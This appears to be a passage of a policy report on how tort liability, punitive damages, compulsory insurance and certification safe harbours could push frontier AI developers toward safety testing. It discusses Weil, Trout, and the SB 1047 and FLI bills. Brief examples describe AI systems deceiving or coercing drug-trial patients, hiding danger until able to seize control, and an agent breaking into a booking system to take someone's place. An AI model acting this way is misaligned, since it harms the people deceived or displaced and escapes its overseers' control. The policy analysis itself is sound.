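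Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks the first consideration is decisive for AI. Nobody in government knows which steps would make a frontier model safe, and liability leaves the company to work that out. If a developer sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would like it to wait, perhaps six months, for better safety tools. Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

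Companies don't always know more than regulators, though. Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't, and finds that regulation can then correct companies that underestimate the danger. Governments that keep methods of attack secret have this kind of knowledge. Shavell also favours regulation when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are hard to sue, and both may be true of AI developers for the largest harms. A required safety case partly avoids the weakness of a uniform standard, because each developer has to make an argument about its own model.

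### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible. Some would destroy the courts or kill everybody who could sue, and others would bankrupt the company and its insurers. To address this uncollectable harm, Weil proposes charging developers for these risks through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

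Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and several become ill and sue. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the case shows that the developer released a system it couldn't control. The jury would therefore add to the damages a share of the uncollectable harm that a reasonable developer should have expected at the time of release.

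Suppose models of this kind cause an expected $1 trillion of uncollectable harm for every 10,000 warning incidents. Each incident should then carry $100 million in extra damages. A developer that expects three incidents a year would expect to pay an extra $300 million, and would have reason to spend up to that much on removing the underlying danger.

Warning incidents differ in size and in how closely they are related to a catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* allows for this with a formula:

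S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

S is the extra amount for one victim, and N is the total uncollectable harm expected from the developer's conduct. C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total for all victims whom the developer could compensate. The last fraction compares the victim's injury with the average one, and is larger the more that precautions against that injury would also help prevent a catastrophe. In the illustration, the extra amount would be $200 million for an incident twice as closely related to catastrophe as the average, and $10 million for one a tenth as closely related.

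A developer could try to prevent the warning incidents without reducing the greater danger, for instance by training its model never to lie to patients while leaving it willing to deceive everyone else. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to how the small harm relates to the large one. The formula also spreads the total over whatever incidents remain. If the developer halved the number of incidents but left the $1 trillion risk unchanged, it would owe $200 million for each remaining incident. But a developer that eliminated warning incidents completely would pay nothing.

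### Obstacles to the proposal

American courts now award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, so a developer that was merely careless would not owe them. Legislators could change that, but they can't change the constitutional limits on the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims received $2 million in compensation, the extra $100 million would be 50 times that amount. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

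Weil has a precedent in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But most of that potential harm would have fallen on the party that sued. The damages Weil proposes would go considerably further by covering risks to the whole world.

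N is also hard to estimate. If $1 trillion of harm is expected for every 1,000 incidents, each incident should carry $1 billion in damages, but if the same harm is expected for every 100,000 incidents, each should carry only $10 million. Weil suggests that evaluators take each route to catastrophe and estimate the chance that the model could follow it, then the chance that it would. The total would be a lower limit, since evaluators can't include routes they haven't thought of. Weil also argues that juries don't need to be precise as long as their mistakes aren't biased, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

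That argument fails when the company might go bankrupt. Suppose the correct award is $100 million, and juries are equally likely to say $20 million or $180 million. A developer worth $100 million can't pay the larger award in full, so it would pay only $60 million on average. The same problem arises for much richer companies if the risk includes human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify $80 billion in punitive damages, even without counting future generations. Weil now combines the proposal with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

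Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would make clear to a developer what to fix, and thinks developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. The awards would give developers another reason not to estimate catastrophic risks in a safety case. Weil's formula would include risks the developer should have known about, but a jury without test results would have to guess how large they were, and the developer might expect the guess to be too low.

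Weil concedes that the method can't deal with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. If a model behaved well until it was able to seize control, there would be nobody to sue beforehand. A developer would also have paid no damages beforehand if the first serious misuse of its model were a successful biological attack. This gap is important because these are among the dangers for which people most want safety cases.

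### Polluters and their parent companies

Nobody has measured the effect of liability on frontier AI developers, but researchers have studied it in other industries. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, examined American industries whose workers faced hazards that take years to cause illness. As companies became more exposed to lawsuits, hazardous work moved into small companies with few assets. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. When President George H. W. Bush signed an oil-spill law in 1990, he feared a similar shift from the major oil companies to small shippers with few assets.

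A later study comes closer to isolating the judgment-proof problem. Under an American law on polluted sites, some federal courts made parent companies pay for cleaning up after subsidiaries that they controlled. In 1998 the Supreme Court narrowed this liability in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) compares, before and after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection from it with plants whose parents were little affected. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5% to 9% relative to the second. Plants in the first group had invested less in reducing pollution and didn't seem to be producing more.

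This is good evidence that companies take less care when others may have to pay. It supports making parent companies liable for their AI subsidiaries, and suggests watching for developers that put risky models into companies with few assets. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. The ruling changed how much parent companies would pay but did not abolish liability. Factories also release pollutants every year, so managers can see what they are saving, whereas an AI catastrophe might never happen and managers may find it easier to ignore.

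### Medical implants

Strong liability can also make companies withdraw from useful work. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon supplied by DuPont. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon added to suppliers' alarm, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

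*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of materials did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers special protection from such lawsuits.

The implant case is a warning about joint and several liability for AI, since developers supply models to many businesses they don't control. A developer might stop serving hospitals if they brought in little money and many lawsuits, just as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. It is less likely to give up frontier models altogether, because they are its main business. Galasso and Luo counted patents, not injuries, so their result doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. Some of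 the implants that were never developed might have failed too.

### Doctors

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of how the risk of being sued relates to the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. In obstetrics, nine of 16 studies found no link between liability and outcomes such as birth injuries, and the other seven found limited evidence of one. All seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found no link.

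One likely reason is that few injured patients sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio and colleagues, 1991) examined hospital records in New York and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. At that rate, the developer in the example would expect to pay no more than $4 million for releasing its model untested. Insurers also pay most of the damages against doctors, often without raising the careless doctor's premium much.

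The studies mostly compare places or periods with somewhat different levels of liability, so they don't show what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all. Doctors also work under licensing rules and professional standards that may already account for most of their caution, whereas AI developers have few comparable rules. Trout finds that ordinary insurance policies largely exclude losses from catastrophes, so a developer would probably have to pay most of those damages itself. Malpractice is a closer parallel for small everyday claims, most of which Trout thinks existing policies cover.

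## Could insurers demand the evidence?

Liability often fails to deter because the developer can't pay for the harm. A law could require developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model, as nearly every American state requires of car owners. The insurer would have to pay victims up to a stated limit, so it would want to know how dangerous the model was before agreeing to cover it.

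The developer would apply for cover and submit its evidence. The insurer would examine the evidence, or hire specialists to do so, and then quote a premium, ask for changes or refuse. A developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model. The insurer would keep monitoring the developer after the release because it would still have to pay for any accident. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes one-year policies that cover a developer's whole business instead of a single model. The insurer would reconsider the price if the developer began a new frontier training run, decided to publish a model's weights, or found that a model could do more than the insurer had assumed.

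The developer worth $100 million, whose model has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, skipped the $20 million test because it expected to lose only $10 million. If it must buy $2 billion of insurance, an insurer has to charge at least $200 million to cover the untested model, which the developer can't afford. Testing first, and adding safeguards if necessary, costs $25 million on average and leaves the insurer with almost no risk to charge for. The insurance requirement makes the developer pay for the risk when it decides whether to release the model, rather than after somebody is hurt.

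The required cover has to be large, however. With a $100 million policy, releasing the untested model would cost $10 million in premium and another $10 million in the developer's own expected losses, so the developer still wouldn't test. The premium must also depend on the evidence, because an insurer that charged the same for tested and untested models would give developers no reason to test.

Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if victims can't win in court, the premium will be low however dangerous the model is.

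### What an insurer would want from a safety case

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate the chance of a claim in the coming year and its likely size. Most AI safety cases would not provide either estimate. For instance, the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is meant to show that a model scores below an apprentice hacker, and someone would still have to convert that into an expected loss in dollars.

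But an insurer can work with weaker evidence than a regulator, because it can respond to doubt by charging more. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover, and experts put the yearly chance of a full payout anywhere between 0.1% and 2%. The expected yearly payout is between $1 million and $20 million, and a cautious insurer would charge for the top of the range. If a larger experiment showed that the chance was at most 0.5%, the premium could fall by about $15 million, so the developer would have a reason to pay for the experiment. Weil describes the extra charge for uncertainty as a tax on opacity. This kind of pricing would suit results like those of the 40-person trial, which a regulator has to treat as a pass or a failure.

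The insurer could also write the conditions of the safety case into the policy, so that a developer that switched off a filter would risk losing its cover. The insurer would need to know how many claims a single fault could cause, which matters less to a regulator deciding about one hazard. If thousands of businesses use the same model, they may all suffer losses in the same week.

Insurance creates moral hazard, because a company whose insurer will pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurers try to counter this by making the customer bear part of each loss and by inspecting what the customer does. Compulsory insurance makes the public safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

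### Who should hire the examiner?

Weil offers insurance as an alternative to proposals for state-licensed private verifiers, which developers would choose and pay to certify them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a lenient credit-rating agency, and Weil expects developers to do the same with verifiers. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need technical expertise to recognise the leniency. The proposals rely on private verifiers because the government lacks that expertise.

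An insurer could employ the same experts, and would lose its own money if they were wrong. Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods. Its early backers in 1894 were fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because buyers want safe appliances. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people who had never bought the product. Under Weil's plan, the government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

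The best reply comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the research. The paper finds that insurers are withdrawing from AI because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' safety controls exist. Making insurance compulsory would not give insurers this information. They will be able to price the risk only after somebody writes standards and licenses people to check whether they are met.

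This is a convincing argument that insurers need verifiers, but not that developers should choose them. The insurer could hire a licensed verifier itself, as Weil suggests.

Competition between insurers is a harder problem for Weil, because one that demands a full safety case may lose the developer to a rival that asks for a short form. Weil answers that a lenient insurer will lose money on claims. Claims come quickly in car insurance, but an insurer might collect premiums for decades before an AI catastrophe. Trout notes that underwriters may charge too little for slow-developing risks and leave the losses to their successors. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because those would bankrupt the insurer too. Insurers would therefore have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would monitor the extreme risks.

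### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' attempts to improve their customers' computer security have mostly failed, and expect AI to be at least as difficult.

Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks from the start. Companies had to report leaks of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept the others secret, so early policies covered little except data breaches. Later, insurers failed to foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Attacks involving AI may be even harder to count.

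Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance.

Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions to demand. Their records of past claims often didn't show what protections the victim had, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want this written down where it might come up in court. This is the most worrying part of the record for safety cases, because an insurer can reduce its losses by making its customer safer, but may be able to do so more cheaply by helping the customer avoid creating evidence.

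The last difficulty was the risk of a catastrophe. So many companies rely on the same software and cloud providers that one cyberattack could bring claims from every industry, which made insurers cautious about how much cover to sell. Insurers could face the same problem with AI, because a few developers now supply models to much of the economy.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may do well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and frequent enough to count. For most other AI risks, they want the government to require incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. They acknowledge that regulators also don't know which safeguards work best.

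Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that data on AI is easier to get than data on nuclear reactors was, because anyone with access to a model can attack it cheaply to see how it fails. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but did the research before taking the job.

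Cyber insurance has been profitable, according to Trout's figures. Trout writes that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, a share known as the loss ratio. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' ratio was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and has since returned to its earlier level.

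These figures don't rebut Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can make money from customers whose security never improves. By Trout's own benchmark, a ratio below 40% suggests insurers were charging too much. Trout concedes that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers priced each customer correctly. Even crude pricing could slow developers down, since a company that released models more widely would pay more. But it would not lower the premium of a developer that produced a better safety case.

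### When insurance makes companies more careful

In a longer analysis from December 2025, Trout examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. The first condition is that companies would take too little care without insurance. Frontier developers probably do, partly because they are racing each other. Safety research is also expensive, and rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, so each would like the others to pay for preventing accidents.

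The second requirement is that insurers make a serious effort. Trout finds that they try hardest when they have a few large customers and could lose a lot on each. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Clear, strict liability also helps, because it leaves less to gain from hiring lawyers.

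Trout supports compulsory insurance by citing two studies as evidence that insurance requirements can reduce serious environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) examined oil and gas producers in Texas, which had to post bonds as a financial guarantee against damage they might leave behind. Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther (2011) studied underground fuel tanks, whose leaks can contaminate water supplies. However, other studies suggest that for small, frequent pollution, insurance has little benefit or even makes companies more careless.

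Evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion but is harder to apply. American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, according to a study that Trout cites, but they were volunteers and already safer than average. Trout also notes that workplace injury rates in the United States halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable and insurers sent in safety engineers. Machines and working practices were improving at the same time, so insurers did not cause the whole decline.

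Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has only a few large developers, and the possible losses are big enough to interest insurers. But the technology changes quickly, courts have decided few cases, and criminals may cause much of the harm on purpose. Trout concludes that a useful market won't form without a carefully written law.

A badly written law would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurance companies they own. A captive has no independent reason to question its parent's safety case.

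Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance, ban captives that insure only their owner, and forbid insurers to exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, compared with the usual 0.5% or less for cyber policies. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If they agreed to sell $2 billion of cover at 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year, a little more than Anthropic's revenue for one day in the third quarter of 2026.

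To make such cover available, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and have the government threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers don't. The mutual or the pool would probably be the only insurer in its market. This is a drawback under a negligence rule, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. A single insurer could keep its payouts down by making sure that no developer tested much more thoroughly than the others. It would gain nothing by doing this under strict liability.

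### What insurers sell in 2026

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to exclude AI losses from business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation.

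An insurer that applies for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. A July 2026 industry report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies and had not been priced. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears about coverage are exaggerated and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

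That market is small, but its insurers do ask for evidence. Munich Re agrees with its customer on an error rate for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires customers to meet its own safety standard, with outside tests every three months, and covers up to $50 million. Armilla offers up to $25 million for inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, among other losses. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI, and the evidence concerns reliability in a particular job. An insurer could learn little from it about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

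The leading developers have much less cover than they might need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. At $10 million per death, that would compensate for 30 deaths, fewer than California's threshold for a catastrophe. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

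Secrecy is part of the problem. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June that insurers can't judge models such as Mythos because Anthropic restricts access to them and public tests have become too easy. A developer could show an insurer its safety case in confidence, but it has little to gain when insurers offer so little cover.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover commercial reactors on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system that now has three layers. Each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors also contribute, and the federal government provides further backing.

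American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist insurer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Early insurers also judged the danger more accurately than the government did. According to Trout, they estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running one reactor, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but regulators and the industry's own inspectors were also working to prevent them.

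*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, even if it had been careful, which would avoid long arguments over blame. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require insurance. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, and the government would take on losses too large for them.

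If only the developer were liable, a company that connected a model to a power grid without basic precautions would owe victims nothing for the resulting catastrophe. But Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently.

CSIS warns that AI differs from nuclear power in ways that matter for this design. Reactors stand in known places under one regulator, and it is obvious which one has failed. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and lawyers might spend years disputing whether these counted as one catastrophe. The drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over a $1.4 billion claim from the NotPetya attack, which the insurers argued was an act of war.

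### What the cap does to incentives

A $200 billion cap could discourage worthwhile precautions, though Trout suggests that raising it far above that level would not make developers more careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Precautions that halve this chance save society $5 billion on average, but with the cap they save the developer and its insurers only $1 billion. If the precautions cost $2 billion, the developer won't take them. Precautions that only limit the harm to $500 billion would save the developer nothing, because the harm would still exceed the cap.

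A cap can still be an improvement. Without compulsory cover, a developer that could pay at most $20 billion would save only $100 million by halving the chance. Trout therefore wants the cap set well above what developers could pay on their own. A cap below that level would reduce the richest companies' incentive to lower the risk.

Insurers could cover only about $20 billion of a $200 billion cap, so someone else has to provide the other $180 billion. Weil suggests that all frontier developers share any catastrophe costs above the insurance, as nuclear reactor operators do. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals. But if five developers shared those costs equally, the one whose model caused the catastrophe would pay only a fifth of them.

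Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, much like insurance premiums. They would lose the cash if a defined catastrophe occurred. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence.

The government would probably have to cover the rest. If it did so for free, developers would have no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that taxpayers would pay for. Trout proposes that it charge premiums based on each developer's risk. To set those premiums, officials would need the expertise to judge how far to believe the safety cases, and Weil hoped the government could do without that expertise.

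## How could a statute tie liability to evidence shown before release?

Insurers reward a developer's safety evidence with lower premiums. Legislators could also change the liability rule so that a developer's liability after an accident depends on what it could show before release. They could make developers pay for catastrophes regardless of how careful they were, let the state enforce reasonable care before anyone is hurt, protect developers who prove good practice from some lawsuits, or presume that a developer without an adequate safety case was at fault.

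These rules would treat small and large harms very differently. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a small case from Australia, in which a man's AI agent is said to have broken into the booking system for a full fitness class and taken another customer's place for him. That incident and the hypothetical attack on a hospital help show what each proposal would change.

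### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for legislators to adopt. Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe. Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable, so start-ups that build on them, universities and ordinary users would be exempt.

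The fitness class falls far below these thresholds. The hospital attack killed one patient and cost $30 million, so the victims would have to argue that it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. If they failed, they could still bring ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, because the bill adds to existing law without replacing any of it.

Under this bill, a developer doesn't have to show any evidence before release. It gains from testing only if testing prevents a catastrophe. In the worked example, that is enough reason to test if the developer always has to pay for the harm. But if two models each cause 200 deaths, their developers owe the same compensation, even if one spent a year testing and the other did nothing. The careful developer's safety case might spare it punitive damages, but would do little else for it.

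The bill rewards outcomes, apparently on purpose. The institute argues that nobody can trust the leading companies to take reasonable care. If courts had to weigh each developer's evidence, victims would again depend on records that the developer holds. The drawback is that the bill itself gives regulators nothing to review before release, and an overconfident developer may see no need to test.

Under the bill, developers couldn't escape payment by making their business customers cover the cost, forcing victims into private arbitration or arguing that the model "acted on its own". The training threshold is easier to get around. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models arrived would have missed models plainly at the frontier. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement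 learning after the main training. A developer that got more ability from each operation could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Developers that publish their weights would be liable for five years after release, including for models that other people derive from theirs, as long as the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable. The time limit tells developers when this liability ends, but the weights would remain usable, and victims of later catastrophes would have to rely on ordinary law. The foreseeability condition also gives developers a reason to leave hazards out of a safety case, because a written list would help victims show that the company foresaw the danger. That reason is small, since courts normally ask what a careful company would have foreseen.

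Evidence would count for more under a companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective. One factor concerns the mechanisms for human control, so a developer with good records of how those mechanisms performed in tests could use the records as evidence in court.

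### Reasonable care before anyone is hurt

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, tied liability to evidence more directly. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before release, the developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, write and follow a safety protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

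If the state's attorney general sued, the court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how rigorously the company had investigated and documented the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, but a thorough search for dangers would have strengthened the company's defence. In the worked example, failing to test would have counted against the developer.

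The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before it hurt anyone, but fines required actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine would have been at most $10 million, less than the $25 million our developer saves by not testing. The developer would have worried far more about a court order that kept the model off the market.

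The state would have carried the burden of proof. With an inconclusive result like that of the 40-person trial, the attorney general would have struggled to show that the risk was unreasonable. Proving that a company had skipped the assessment altogether would have been easier, so the easiest way to comply might have been an assessment with undemanding tests. Comparing a company with other developers also would not have exposed a poor protocol if every company had written one.

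Weil complains that courts rarely ask whether a company should have gone ahead at all. This applies less to SB 1047, because the bill forbade release when the risk was unreasonable. Weil also doubts that officials know which precautions work, which is a more serious objection to the bill because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge before any accident had revealed what was wrong.

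Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The first objection is a fair criticism of using training cost to measure danger. The second seems weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a general chat service could help somebody make a weapon without being deployed in a setting that looks risky.

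OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to address the issue. Anthropic asked legislators to reduce enforcement before harm occurs and to let the quality of a company's protocol count in court after a catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Congress is now discussing a similar duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some releases and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text. Much would depend on whether "with the goal of" requires a company to show that its precautions work, or only that it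 intended them to work.

### Protection in exchange for certification

A safe harbour encourages developers to meet a standard by protecting them from some liability. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed in 2025 that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Taking part would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over misuse by their users. In the hospital example, a certified developer would not have to pay for what the criminal did with its model. It would still be liable if its own agent broke into the hospital without anybody asking it to. The protection also would not cover claims under other kinds of law, such as consumer protection.

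Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete with different methods, under government oversight meant to stop them from competing to be lenient. They would certify companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now update their models almost every week. Certifying companies would also cover internal deployment. But a company-wide certificate, like a company's safety policy, doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The certifying body could address this by requiring a safety case for each major model.

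California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took the same approach. Private bodies chosen by the attorney general would certify developers, and a certificate would help them in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. How much such a clause protects a developer depends on its form. If the certificate is a complete defence, the victim loses as soon as the developer produces it, but if it only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the victim can still win by showing that it didn't.

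An Illinois proposal reportedly backed by OpenAI would limit the liability of developers that publish safety reports. It would require much less than certification, because a company can publish a report that shows very little, or one that shows its model is dangerous. An independent auditor, like those Illinois requires under SB 315, could at least check that the report was true.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. Its text, as given by congress.wiki, would protect developers from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It would not protect them for recklessness or wilful misconduct. To qualify, a developer must publish certain documents before deployment and keep them up to date. These include a model card and the main design specifications,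 according to PYMNTS.

The RISE Act would not affect the fitness class or the hospital attack, since neither involves a professional advising a client. The Act makes most sense where the professional can catch the model's mistakes, which the documents are meant to help with. The documents don't amount to a safety case, because nobody has to use them to argue that the product is safe enough.

### The certificate as a minimum

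A safe harbour can remove a developer's reason to look for further dangers. Suppose all the harm in the worked example would come from misuse, and certification requires a test that catches half of dangerous models. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 5%, which leaves an expected loss of about $105 million. Another test, costing $5 million, would catch any remaining danger. Including the chance of having to install the $50 million safeguards, the developer would expect to spend about $8 million on this precaution.

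A developer that is liable for the harm will run the second test, but one with full protection from misuse claims won't, because it owes nothing either way. The protected developer's certificate may be honest, but the public is still exposed to a danger that a $5 million test could have found.

One remedy is to limit the protection. If the certified developer still had to pay a tenth of the damages, it would expect to lose about $10.5 million by skipping the second test, so it would run the test. A legislature could also withdraw protection above a certain amount of harm, although this would have little effect on a developer that couldn't pay such a sum. Ball would limit protection to misuse, which leaves developers fully liable for what their models do unprompted and keeps their full incentive to test for it.

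Legislators could also make protection depend on candour. A developer would lose it by hiding a bad result from the certifying body or failing to report a danger it discovered later. But a condition that covered only known problems would again reward ignorance. The RISE Act, for example, calls for developers to describe a product's "known limitations", and a company that has hardly tested its product would have few to describe. The condition would work better if it covered everything a stated set of tests would have revealed. Victims would also need access to the relevant company records before a court dismissed their claim, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been candid.

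A revocable certificate works well for an online service. The certifying body can withdraw it when new evidence appears, and from that day the developer is liable if it keeps the model running. Once weights have been downloaded, withdrawing the certificate prevents little harm, and the developer would become liable for harm it could no longer stop. A developer that foresees this might test more thoroughly before publishing the weights, or it might decide that the certificate isn't worth applying for.

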